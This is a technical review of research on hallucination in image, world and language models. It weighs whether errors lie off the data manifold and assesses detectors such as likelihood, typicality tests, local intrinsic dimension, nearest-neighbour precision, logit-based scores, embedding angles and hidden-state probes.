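*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) examines a world model, which predicts what an environment will look like after a given action. Programs that control robots or play games can plan with these predictions, so a false one can lead to a bad decision. Hansen and Wang built a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

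The model compresses each frame into a code, predicts the next code from the action, and turns the result back into an image. Hansen and Wang found three types of hallucination:

- In perceptual hallucination, the model misdraws the scene before it predicts anything. Shown an unseen maze, it may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze from its training data.
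- In action-marginalised hallucination, the model predicts a plausible future that hardly depends on the action.
- In scene-diverging hallucination, something physically implausible happens, such as the ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after a point. This is most common in situations with little training data.

In the maze example, the false image resembles the training data and the correct one does not, so the error moves towards the data manifold. The Pong error fits the off-manifold account better, although the individual frames may look ordinary and only their sequence may be impossible.

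Hansen and Wang attribute all three types to poor coverage, meaning too few training examples of a particular combination of situation and action. Coverage concerns the model's input, so under their explanation the output can still be familiar.

The researchers tested three warning signs. The round-trip residual measures how much a predicted code changes when the model turns it into an image and compresses it again. Flow instability measures how much a prediction changes between denoising steps, much like the variance filter of Aithal and colleagues. Inter-seed variance measures how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise. They divided each measure by the amount of motion in the scene. On 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, all three had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with prediction accuracy.

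The table gives the AUROC for identifying tasks with hallucinations. An action counted as ignored if shuffling the actions raised the model's error by no more than 10%. A scene counted as diverging if the prediction was no closer to the real future than a repeat of the last frame.

| Measure | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Flow instability | 0.87 | 0.94 |
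| Inter-seed variance | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Motion in the scene alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The warning signs predict diverging scenes only about as well as motion alone. Motion probably does well because repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little moves. The number of training frames, the crudest measure of coverage, is barely better than guessing. The warning signs do add some predictive value for ignored actions.

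The redrawn maze also poses a problem for the round-trip residual. Hansen and Wang expect a false layout to change when the model compresses it again, because the layout lies off the manifold of images that the model can represent. But a copy of a training maze should change very little. On the ten unseen tasks, the residual was large, at 3.9 compared with about 1 after training on new data, so many of the false images there were probably not clean copies of familiar scenes.

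The first remedy was to change how often the model saw each task. Long tasks dominate the data, with the 20 largest supplying 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest 0.7%. When Hansen and Wang continued training with every task equally likely, all three warning signs fell and predictions improved by 0.88 decibels, or roughly 18% less squared error. The model still reproduced the appearance of unseen tasks just as badly.

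They collected 50 new recordings for each of those tasks, choosing actions for which the round-trip residual predicted the most hallucination. They then scored how well a program could perform the tasks by planning with the model, on a scale from 0 to 1. These recordings raised the score from 0.28 to 0.33, while recordings of experts or human players raised it to 0.36. Recordings of random actions lowered it to 0.23, even though they made the model's images of the new tasks far more accurate. Each score comes from only three attempts per task, so the smaller differences may be noise.

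A compression network that other developers had trained on far more video reproduced the unseen tasks almost perfectly without any new data, which further supports the coverage explanation. These results all come from simulations and a fairly small model, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether they hold for larger models or real robots.

### Whether these images leave the conditional distribution

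Defenders of the off-manifold account can reply that these images do leave the conditional distribution for their input. A T1 scan of a healthy brain is extremely improbable for a patient whose FLAIR scan clearly shows a tumour. The input frame shows where the maze's walls are, so almost no image except the right one fits it.

This is a good reply for both cases, and it can also help detect the error. If researchers know how a scanner produces its measurements, they can calculate the measurements a proposed image would have produced and compare them with the actual ones. A clear mismatch shows that the image is outside the conditional distribution, even if nobody knows what is inside the patient. *Hallucinations in medical devices* describes a method based on this idea, the null-space shuttle, which lets a network fill in only what the measurements don't determine.

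But the reply fails for errors about details the measurements don't determine. Suppose 30% of the patients with a particular blurry scan have a tumour. A model that samples from the exact posterior will show a tumour in 30% of its outputs for that scan, and by definition it never leaves the conditional distribution. Given the scan, each sample is independent of the patient's true condition, so the model shows a tumour that isn't there in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases and misses a real one in another 21%. It is wrong about 42% of these patients, whereas a model that always showed healthy tissue would be wrong about 30%, though it would miss every tumour.

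No detector that sees only the scan and the output could tell the invented tumours from the real ones. Among outputs that show a tumour for this scan, the two have the same distribution, so the detector's AUROC would be 0.5. These are factual errors rather than faithfulness errors, because the image is consistent with the scan but not with the patient's body.

A density threshold wouldn't fix the reply, since an outcome with a probability of 30% isn't rare. If a tumour had a probability of 0.1%, a threshold could flag invented tumours, but it would flag real ones too. The defender could also compare the output with images that fit the patient instead of the scan. Every invented tumour would then be outside the distribution, but only because the distribution is defined by the truth about the patient. The manifold of true statements has the same weakness.

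Real models are not exact posterior samplers, so some of their errors probably contradict the input, as CycleGAN's did, while others fill in missing detail wrongly. The false loops of bowel in the CT example could be either, because a low-resolution scan may be compatible with several arrangements of the bowel.

An exact sampler still has to guess what the scan doesn't determine, just as a calibrated language model has to guess a birthday it has never seen. A single sample doesn't show a doctor how uncertain the diagnosis is, but 100 samples from the same scan would. If the scan leaves a 30% chance of a tumour, about 30 of them would show one.

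## Whether distance from the data manifold can be measured

A scan with an invented tumour may lie among real scans, while under the off-manifold account a picture of a seven-fingered hand is supposed to lie some distance from pictures of real hands. Checking either claim requires a way to measure distance from the manifold. For photographs and text, that distance can only be estimated, and the estimates assume that a manifold exists.

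### House numbers that outscore photographs

The simplest estimate of distance from the data manifold is likelihood, the probability density that a trained model assigns to an item. Training raises the likelihood of real examples, and because the total probability is fixed, unfamiliar items should get less of it. Researchers proposed as early as 1994 that a program could use low density to recognise inputs unlike its training data.

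Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) using Glow, a normalizing flow. This type of model turns an image into noise through reversible steps, which lets it calculate the image's probability density exactly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

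They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits that a compression program based on the model would need for each of an image's 3,072 numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.464 bits per dimension on average, while images of house numbers needed 2.389. The difference over a whole image is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house-number image a density around 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph.

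The same thing happened when they trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, and two other types of model behaved the same way. But the effect appeared only when the training images were more complicated than the test images. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 photographs. The CIFAR-10 model never generated anything that looked like a house number, although it assigned house numbers high density. A detector that treats low density as a sign of leaving the data manifold would accept the house numbers and reject the photographs.

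Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the direction of the effect by splitting the average log-likelihood into two parts:

average log-likelihood of Q under the model = −KL(Q ‖ model) − H(Q)

Here Q is the distribution of the test images. The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits them, and the entropy H(Q) measures how unpredictable they are in themselves. Simple images have low entropy, which can offset a bad fit.

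The Glow results allow a rough check. A Glow model trained on house numbers needed 2.057 bits per dimension to encode them, so their entropy is at most about that. The model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 2.389 for the same images, so its poor fit added at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. This model had not been trained on house numbers, but they were so simple that it still needed fewer bits for them than for photographs.

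### Typical sets

The entropy argument doesn't explain how a model can give an image a very high density and never generate anything like it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the geometry of high-dimensional spaces explains this.

In a 1,000-dimensional bell curve centred at zero, with a variance of 1 in every direction, a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each of which is 1 on average. Samples therefore lie about √1,000, or 31.6, from the centre. The log density at distance r is r²/2 lower than at the centre, so at 31.6 it is 500 lower. The density at the centre is therefore about 10²¹⁷ times the density where the samples are.

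Even so, almost no samples land near the centre, because that region has so little volume. The volume of a thin shell around the centre grows with the 999th power of its radius, which outweighs the falling density until the radius reaches about 31.6. About 95% of samples lie at radii between 30.2 and 33.0. The shell between those radii is the typical set, the outcomes whose log density is close to the average.

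Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a bell curve centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but samples never look like it. This is a problem for any definition that, like Aithal and colleagues', treats a hallucination as a sample with a density below some threshold ε. The grey image could never count as a hallucination, even if researchers knew the true density.

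A density can therefore be suspiciously high as well as low. Nalisnick and colleagues built a test that compares the average log-likelihood of a batch of images with the average for the training data, and rejects the batch if the two differ too much in either direction. They set the limit by repeatedly drawing batches from real images not used in training. The test worked in several cases where likelihood alone had failed, but its success with the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of model.

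Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that very different data can have similar likelihoods, which would make this test fail. In the 1,000-dimensional example, a point with one coordinate of 31.6 and 999 coordinates of zero has a typical density, so the test would accept it even though no real sample would look like that.

### Density and probability mass

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) connects the paradox to local intrinsic dimension (LID). The probability of landing in a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a region can have very high density and almost no probability if it is thin enough.

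Their example has two bell curves in three dimensions. The familiar data form a pancake, which is wide in two directions and very thin in the third. The unfamiliar data form a needle, which is long in one direction and very thin in the other two. Suppose the width and the length are both 1, the thickness is 10⁻⁹, and the model gives the needle a probability of only one in a million. The density at the middle of the needle is then

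10⁻⁶ × (1 / 10⁻⁹) = 1,000

times the density at the middle of the pancake. A million samples would contain about one from the needle. This also explains why the effect runs only from complicated images to simple ones. Simple images vary in fewer directions, so a model can give them a high density without giving them any noticeable probability.

Such a model still gives house numbers too high a density, since CIFAR-10 presumably contains none and their true density should be zero. But correcting the mistake would hardly change the training loss, because the model gives them so little total probability. Kamkari and colleagues also found flows that gave their own samples lower likelihoods than unfamiliar images. Those samples come from the model's own distribution, so a poor fit to the training data can't be the whole explanation.

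The detector they built from this idea classes an image as unfamiliar if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its LID is low. For a flow, they estimated LID by counting the directions in which the model stretches its starting noise by more than a small amount. For a diffusion model, they used the fact that, near a surface, scores point straight back towards it. They counted the independent directions among those scores and subtracted that number from the total number of dimensions to get the LID.

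The table shows the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Flow, likelihood only | Flow, with LID | Diffusion, likelihood only | Diffusion, with LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Faces | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
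| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These are large improvements, although telling faces from CIFAR-10 photographs remained difficult. A method that corrects the likelihood for how well an image compresses reached 0.84 on house numbers but only 0.48 on faces.

The figures with LID somewhat overstate how well the detector would work in practice. The detector has two thresholds, and Kamkari and colleagues calculated the AUROC from the best pair for each false-alarm rate. Somebody who had never seen the unfamiliar images would have to choose the thresholds without knowing which pair was best. With this scoring, adding LID can never make the result worse, because one of the available threshold settings switches LID off.

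The detector is also poorly suited to malformed images. It accepts an image when its likelihood and LID are both high, and Sobieski and colleagues found that malformed hands tend to have a high LID. The detector would therefore catch such a hand only if the hand's likelihood were low. LID by itself does not measure distance, because house numbers are unlike photographs in varying too little, whereas a hand with an extra finger may vary too much.

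Likelihood has a more basic problem if real images lie exactly on a thin surface, because their density in pixel space is then infinite on the surface and zero elsewhere. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that ordinary likelihood-based models must become numerically unstable as they approach such a distribution in a high-dimensional space. Likelihood is therefore least reliable when the manifold hypothesis is literally true, which is the case the off-manifold account relies on.

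### Distance to the nearest real images

Another approach compares a generated image with its closest real ones instead of estimating densities. This is how researchers usually calculate precision and recall for image generators. In the standard version, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues introduced in 2019, each real image is the centre of a ball that extends to one of its nearest real neighbours, often the third nearest. Together, the balls estimate the data manifold, and precision is the share of generated images that fall inside them. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside balls constructed the same way around generated images.

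The estimate is poor where real images are sparse. Suppose four real images lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the ball around each one reaches its nearest neighbour. The ball around 10 has a radius of 8 and covers everything from 2 to 18. A generated image at 6 counts as realistic, although it lies in the middle of a gap, where errors from mode interpolation occur.

The result also depends on what the program measures. Distances between raw pixels mean little, because shifting a photograph slightly to one side changes most of its pixels. Programs therefore usually compare features that another network extracts. If those features record skin tone and lighting but not the number of fingers, the measured distance between a hand with seven fingers and a normal one can be very small.

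*ManiFPT* (Song, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2024) shows how much the measured distance depends on what is used to represent the manifold. It defines an artifact as the difference between a generated image and the closest point on the data manifold, and a model's fingerprint as the set of all its artifacts. In theory, a model has a precision of 1 exactly when all its artifacts are zero. In practice, the paper uses the nearest training image as the closest point, so even a flawless new photograph would have a nonzero artifact.

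They trained a network to identify the source of an image from its artifact. On images from 12 models trained on CIFAR-10, mixed with real photographs, the best version was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the best earlier method. They measured artifacts in raw pixels, frequencies and the features of two trained networks, and no single space worked best on every dataset. Features from an object-recognition network worked best on CIFAR-10, features from a network trained without labels worked best on one collection of faces, and frequencies worked best on two others.

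*Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models* also measures distance differently. A straight line between two points on a curved surface leaves the surface, and so can an average of several points. The method therefore learns a curved surface from real images, measures distances along it and averages neighbouring images in a way that stays on it. Accuracy rose from 72.0% with straight-line distances to 78.2% on CIFAR-10, and by one or two percentage points on the other datasets. On one dataset of faces, its 74.7% only equals the best result of Song and colleagues, who used a version of their method that the newer paper leaves out of its comparison.

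Fingerprints are good evidence that generated images differ systematically from real ones, but they appear in generated images generally, whether or not the content is wrong. An image of a five-fingered hand can carry the same traces as one with seven fingers. Song and colleagues found that the artifacts grouped mainly by how a model enlarges images inside its network and by its training loss. To support the off-manifold account of hallucination, the artifacts would have to be larger or different in malformed images. The fingerprint experiments test only whether the artifacts reveal the source model.

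Another sign that an image lies off the data manifold is that it changes a lot when a network compresses and rebuilds it, a measure much like the round-trip residual of Hansen and Wang. A small change is weaker evidence that the image lies on the manifold. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show that a network can perfectly rebuild every point on the manifold and some points off it, since nothing in its training prevents this.

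### Local geometry in latent diffusion models

Recent work looks at how an image responds to small changes in the model's internal code. Liang, Chen and Lai (2026), in *Geometric Decoupling*, did this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, which generate a compressed code and then turn it into an image. They measured three things at each code:

- Local scaling is how much the model expands a small region of codes when it turns them into images.
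- Local complexity is how quickly the direction of greatest change rotates from one code to its neighbours, which is a measure of curvature.
- Projected high-frequency energy is how much fine detail, such as edges and texture, changes along that direction.

In Stable Diffusion, the rank correlation between curvature and detail was 0.41 for ordinary prompts but 0.08 for odd ones, such as a melting chair or a fish with legs. The correlation between local scaling and detail stayed above 0.8 for both. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's surface normally curves to produce detail, but that curvature is wasted on conflicts when the prompt describes something impossible. In a picture of a chicken with teeth, the curvature was concentrated on the beak.

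They then tried to separate 500 images made from ordinary prompts from 500 made from odd ones. Curvature had an AUROC of 0.43, local scaling 0.20, and the ratio of curvature to detail 0.82. They describe the first two as failures and the ratio as a success, but reversing the ranking for local scaling gives an AUROC of 0.80, so it separates the two groups nearly as well as the ratio. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the mismatch between curvature and detail is what identifies unfamiliar images.

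The labels are a larger problem for using these measures to find hallucinations. Liang and colleagues based the comparison on the prompts, but a good picture of a melting chair isn't a hallucination if the user asked for one. They acknowledge that an odd prompt doesn't always make a model leave the manifold of natural images. A more relevant test would use a single ordinary prompt, such as "a person waving", and check whether the measures separate hands with five fingers from hands with seven.

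### One manifold or several

The evidence that images have some low-dimensional structure is strong. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues report that studies of common image collections all find that the images vary in orders of magnitude fewer independent directions than they have pixels. They also argue that the number of examples needed to estimate a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension, so if photographs varied in 150,000 independent directions, no realistic training set would be large enough. Image generators do learn from training sets of realistic size, which suggests that photographs vary in far fewer directions.

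None of this shows that the structure is a single manifold. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but Kamkari and colleagues cite work by Brown and colleagues (2023) indicating that image datasets often consist of several separate surfaces with different dimensions, an idea called the union of manifolds hypothesis. The hypothesis is intuitive because a photograph of a crowded street can vary in more ways than one of a plain wall, and there may be no series of natural photographs that connects a truck to a frog.

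If the data lie on separate surfaces, a diffusion model may be unable to avoid some off-manifold outputs, which would give the off-manifold account some support. With a deterministic sampler, the model starts from noise drawn from a connected region. If the image changes continuously with the noise, the possible outputs are also connected, so they can't cover two separate surfaces without including points between them. A good model could still make such outputs extremely rare.

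The same structure makes distance harder to measure. A single LID threshold no longer works, since an LID that is normal for crowded streets could be abnormal for plain walls. The LID estimates are also uncertain. Kamkari and colleagues note that their method for diffusion models gives very different values from established methods, and suggest that their detector works anyway because it uses only how the estimates rank images.

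Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues add that real data may also have corners and other points where no smooth surface fits.

### Tests that reject a manifold for token embeddings

For language models, the clearest evidence against a manifold comes from token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before any other processing. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested these embeddings in GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

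The test counts how many tokens lie within a certain distance of a chosen token, and then increases the distance. On a two-dimensional surface, doubling the distance gives about four times as many tokens, and in three dimensions it gives about eight times as many. More generally, the number grows as

number of tokens within distance r ∝ r^d

where d is the dimension. On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line with slope d. If the slope changes significantly as r increases, the area around the token fails the test.

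Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser structure called a fibre bundle. It is like a sheet of paper, which has three dimensions from very close up but seems to have two from further away. In a fibre bundle, the slope can fall as the distance increases, but it can't rise. A few tokens in GPT-2, Llemma and Mistral failed this test too.

| Model | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Median dimension at short distances | Median dimension at longer distances |
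|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68 of 50,257 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 33 of 32,016 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 of 32,016 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 54 of 50,254 | 108 | 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand failed, and the significance level was also one in a thousand. Without a correction for the number of tests, chance alone would produce around 50 failures in GPT-2. Robinson and colleagues say their p-values allow for multiple testing. Even if they did not, a p-value as low as the smallest for each model (between about 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷) would have roughly a 1% chance or less of occurring among so many tokens. At least some of the failures therefore seem to be real, and one real failure is enough to rule out a smooth manifold of the assumed kind.

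The dimensions also vary widely within each model. In GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens had an estimated short-distance dimension of 20 or less, and another quarter had 531 or more. Llemma's median of 4,096 equals the number of coordinates in each embedding, so at short distances its tokens don't seem to lie on a lower-dimensional surface.

A rejection doesn't prove that no manifold passes through the tokens, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it bends sharply enough. The hypothesis is testable only with a limit on the bending. Robinson and colleagues express this limit as the reach, the distance from the surface within which every point has a single nearest point on it. They had to estimate the reach by looking at graphs for a random sample of tokens. A failed test therefore means that the area around a token either has a feature that no manifold can have, such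 as a sharp point or a change of dimension, or bends more sharply than they assumed.

Sharp bending would also complicate measuring distance from the manifold. Beyond the manifold's reach, a point can have two equally distant nearest points on different parts of the surface, so there may be no single artifact or direction back to the data.

Many of the tokens that failed are word fragments or occur only at the start of a word. Several of those that failed the looser test have more than one meaning or grammatical role, such as "affect" and "monitor", or can be part of a different word, as "wins" is in "winsome". Robinson and colleagues suggest that several meanings may meet at one point in the space, which would explain a break in the surface. They expect prompts containing such tokens to produce less stable answers, but leave experiments on actual answers for later work.

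### Sentences and hidden states

The off-manifold account of language models depends on there being a region of familiar sentences or hidden states, but Robinson and colleagues tested the embeddings of single tokens. They distinguish these from the embedding of a whole sequence, which a model computes later.

They do offer a mathematical reason to expect the irregularities to survive. If all the tokens lie on a surface whose dimension is less than half the number of coordinates in each embedding, then for almost all possible transformers, a long enough response preserves the structure of the input, including its irregularities. By the short-distance estimates, Mistral and Pythia easily meet this condition. GPT-2 narrowly misses it, with a dimension of 389 when half its 768 coordinates is 384, and Llemma misses it by a wide margin. However, "almost all" is meant in the mathematical sense,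 which allows exceptions, and training may produce one of them.

If hidden states turned out to have the same irregularities, a simple version of the off-manifold account could still be right. Distance to a closed set is well defined whether or not the set is smooth, so a hidden state could still be far from every familiar one. The irregularities would undermine only arguments that need a smooth surface, such as Cherukuri and Varshney's proof about which disturbances to a hidden state die out.

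The choice of representation is harder to avoid for text than for images. One photograph can change gradually into another, but there is nothing between the tokens "Canberra" and "Sydney". Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues concentrate on continuous data because a distribution over discrete points needs a different kind of model. Text can form a manifold only in a numerical representation, and two representations may differ in which sentences they place close together, just as pixels and learned features do for images.

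The neighbour-counting test works on any set of points, so researchers could apply it to hidden states from millions of ordinary sentences. That would give far more points than a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and would show whether the states in each layer have a consistent local dimension.

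## Whether detectors of unfamiliar data find false text

Researchers have no agreed way to measure distance from the data manifold, but they can still test one prediction of the off-manifold account. If false answers lie away from real data, methods that recognise unfamiliar data should also recognise false answers. Several of these methods do so better than chance. It is harder to know why, because false answers can differ from true ones in length, wording and the model's uncertainty while writing them, as well as in distance from real text.

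### Two scores adapted from image classifiers

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to label a truck as a cat or a dog. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors look for signs that an input belongs to none of the classes. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) compare this forced choice to a hallucination and adapt two of these detectors to language models. They treat a language model as a classifier that chooses among the tokens in its vocabulary at every step.

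The model makes this choice by comparing its final hidden state, z, with a weight vector for each token. The comparison gives each token a number called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable. The proximity score measures how closely the hidden state points along the weight vector w of that token:

proximity = ‖w‖ · cos(w, z − μ)

Here μ is the average hidden state over the training data, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The boundary score measures how far the hidden state would have to move for another token to overtake the most probable one. For an alternative token c with weight vector w_c, that distance is

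distance to c = (logit of the top token − logit of c) / ‖w − w_c‖

The boundary score divides this by the distance from z to μ and averages the result over the alternatives. Liu and colleagues then average each score over all tokens in an answer and treat a low average as a sign of hallucination.

The first test of the scores used CSQA, a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions that need common sense. Llama 3.2 3B reasoned briefly before choosing an option, and a wrong choice counted as a hallucination. The baseline was perplexity, which is high when a model gives its own words low probabilities. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.632.

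The proximity score needs μ, but averaging over a language model's whole training data isn't practical. When the researchers averaged over CSQA's training questions instead, the score reached an AUROC of only 0.628. They then replaced μ with the point where the logits of all tokens are as nearly equal as possible, which they could calculate from the weights alone. This raised the AUROC to 0.661. The boundary score reached 0.682 with every alternative token and 0.692 with only the 1,000 most probable ones.

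The table adds a second model and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and AQuA. For each column, the second row gives the best result from ten earlier methods, some of which need several answers to the same question.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen 2.5 7B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Best earlier method | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
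| Proximity score | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Boundary score | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The improvements are modest but consistent, although AQuA has only 254 questions, so differences of a few points there could be due to chance. On the larger Qwen 3 32B, the boundary score beat perplexity by 0.04 to 0.11 on the same three sets. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the proximity score reached 0.68 and perplexity 0.64. Liu and colleagues say the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long. The scores need only a single answer and no labelled examples, and they add about 2% to the time per token.

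### Uncertainty between tokens

These results don't show that wrong answers are far from the training data, because neither score measures that distance. The numerator of the boundary formula is the difference between two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.94 and "Sydney" 0.04, the difference is 3.2. If it gives them 0.50 and 0.45, the difference is 0.1. If it wrongly gives "Sydney" 0.94 and "Canberra" 0.04, the difference is again 3.2.

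The boundary score therefore mainly measures how much more probable the top token is than the others. It reached 0.686 on CSQA even when the top token was compared only with the runner-up. It may do better than perplexity because it distinguishes more finely between high levels of confidence. When the top token's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, its logarithm hardly changes, but the log ratio to a runner-up with all the remaining probability doubles from 4.6 to 9.2.

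Only μ represents the training data in either score, and the proximity score did better with the stand-in for μ than with an average of real hidden states. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stand-in is the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero, so multiplying a hidden state by ten changes neither score. However, CSQA's training questions are a poor sample of everything a language model learned from, so a better estimate of μ might have helped.

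Unfamiliar data can make a model uncertain, but so can a difficult sum made of familiar words. All the questions in these tests are ordinary, and Liu and colleagues did not compare answers to familiar and unfamiliar questions. Their results fit the guessing account at least as well as the manifold account, because on the guessing account a model often answers when it should be unsure. The scores would also tend to miss the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues collected, for the same reason that thresholds on certainty missed them.

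### Errors inside and outside the expected region

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, looks at the text of the question and answer instead of the model's internal state. A sentence encoder, a separate network, turns each text into a vector, and the angle between two vectors measures how different the texts are. The encoder's training pulls related texts together, whether or not they are true. From this, Marín derives predictions about three types of error:

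- In an unfaithful answer, the vector is closer to the question than to the source passage that the answer should have used. The ratio of the two angles can detect this. An answer at 40 degrees from the question and 50 degrees from the passage has a ratio of 0.8, and anything below 1 is suspicious.
- A confabulation lies outside the region of answers that suit the question, for example because it invents an institution or a mechanism. An encoder should be able to detect it.
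- A factual error within the right frame has the same vocabulary and form as a correct answer, so the encoder puts the two close together. Marín's example is answering "Sydney" instead of "Canberra".

Under this scheme, only a confabulation leaves the region of suitable answers, so the off-manifold account applies to only some factual errors. The second prediction is close to true by definition, because an answer counts as a confabulation only if its vector lies outside the region. Experiments can still measure how often real errors fall outside it.

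Marín tested the first prediction on 10,000 questions from HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT was told to write false answers. The ratio had an average AUROC of 0.81 across five encoders. But the answer's similarity to the question, which ignores the passage, reached 0.94 with one encoder, so HaluEval's false answers are easy to find without checking them against a source.

### Answers written to be false

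To find out whether that ease was specific to HaluEval, Marín built a set of 212 questions in nine fields, including medicine, finance and programming. A non-expert answered each one from memory. Marín paired these answers with correct ones of similar length, and also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a plausible false answer to each question. In the table, detection means that the correct answer's vector was closer to the question's than the false answer's was, which would happen half the time by chance. The ranges cover four encoders.

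| Source of the false answers | Detection | Similarity between correct and false answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 88–97% | 0.10–0.78 |
| Person answering from memory | 69–78% | 0.72–0.92 |
| Claude, same questions | 73–76% | 0.86–0.96 |

Results on HaluEval therefore greatly overstate what embeddings can do. Marín suggests that detectors pick up traces left by the instruction to write something false. The third row is hard to reconcile with this, because Claude also wrote falsehoods on instruction and its answers were about as hard to detect as the person's. Something else about HaluEval, such as the form or length of its answers, must be at least partly responsible. The problem also affects other work, including Cherukuri and Varshney's work on hallucination basins, where the highest separation scores came partly from HaluEval.

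The human errors also varied by subject. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the person described the repair of misfolded proteins, which brought in vocabulary from a different part of biology. The person's wrong account of the database command GROUP BY had exactly the form of a correct one. Detection was 57%, barely above chance, in subjects where answers follow a template, and 88% in subjects that call for an explanation of how the world works. This is the best evidence that some factual errors lie away from suitable answers while others lie among them.

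One English speaker wrote all 212 false answers, so the figures may reflect that person's habits. Marín tested only English. The vectors come from sentence encoders, and a language model's own hidden states could separate answers that an encoder places close together.

Marín tested errors within the right frame on the 817 pairs of true and false answers in TruthfulQA. Similarity to the question had an AUROC of 0.365, meaning a random true answer was closer to its question than a random false one only 36.5% of the time. A detector that flagged answers far from their questions would therefore flag true answers more often than false ones. An entailment classifier, which judges whether one text follows from another, did worse, at 0.311.

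These results don't quite confirm that such errors are invisible, because a score that is reliably wrong is still informative. Reversing the two rankings would give 0.635 and 0.689, and a classifier trained directly on the vectors reached 0.731. Marín attributes this to style, since TruthfulQA's true answers tend to be longer and more hedged. This explanation is plausible, but the test did not control for style. Pairs that differ only in one name, such as "Canberra" and "Sydney", would test the prediction more directly.

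Marín's measure for confabulations compares the direction from question to answer with the average direction for correct answers. On TruthfulQA it scored 0.535, no better than chance, when the average was calculated from other questions. It scored 0.24 higher than the entailment classifier on claims that experts had marked as inaccurate, but 0.13 lower on sentences from generated biographies. Marín attributes this difference to the mix of error types in each set, but nobody had sorted the errors by type beforehand, so the explanation is untested.

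### Classifiers trained on hidden states

Researchers get much higher scores when they train a classifier, or probe, on hidden states labelled as correct or hallucinated. In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) train a small network on the part of the hidden state that has almost no direct effect on the logits. This part lies along about 5% of the directions, which they identify from the matrix of token weights that turns the final hidden state into logits. They call these directions the reasoning subspace, on the theory that it holds intermediate work that doesn't directly affect the next word. The detector had an AUROC of 0.928 on TriviaQA with Qwen 2.5 7B.

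The way the researchers divided their data inflated that score. The model gave ten answers to each question, and the released code puts a random 75% of the answers in the training set. The chance that all ten answers to a question land on the same side is

0.75¹⁰ + 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.056

so about 94% of the questions appear in both training and testing. A detector can then score well by recognising questions that the model usually gets wrong. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, ran HARP again with each question entirely on one side. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, the AUROC with Qwen fell from 0.81 to 0.68. Across two models and four datasets, it fell by 0.08 on average. Their own detector, LOTUS, lost a similar amount.

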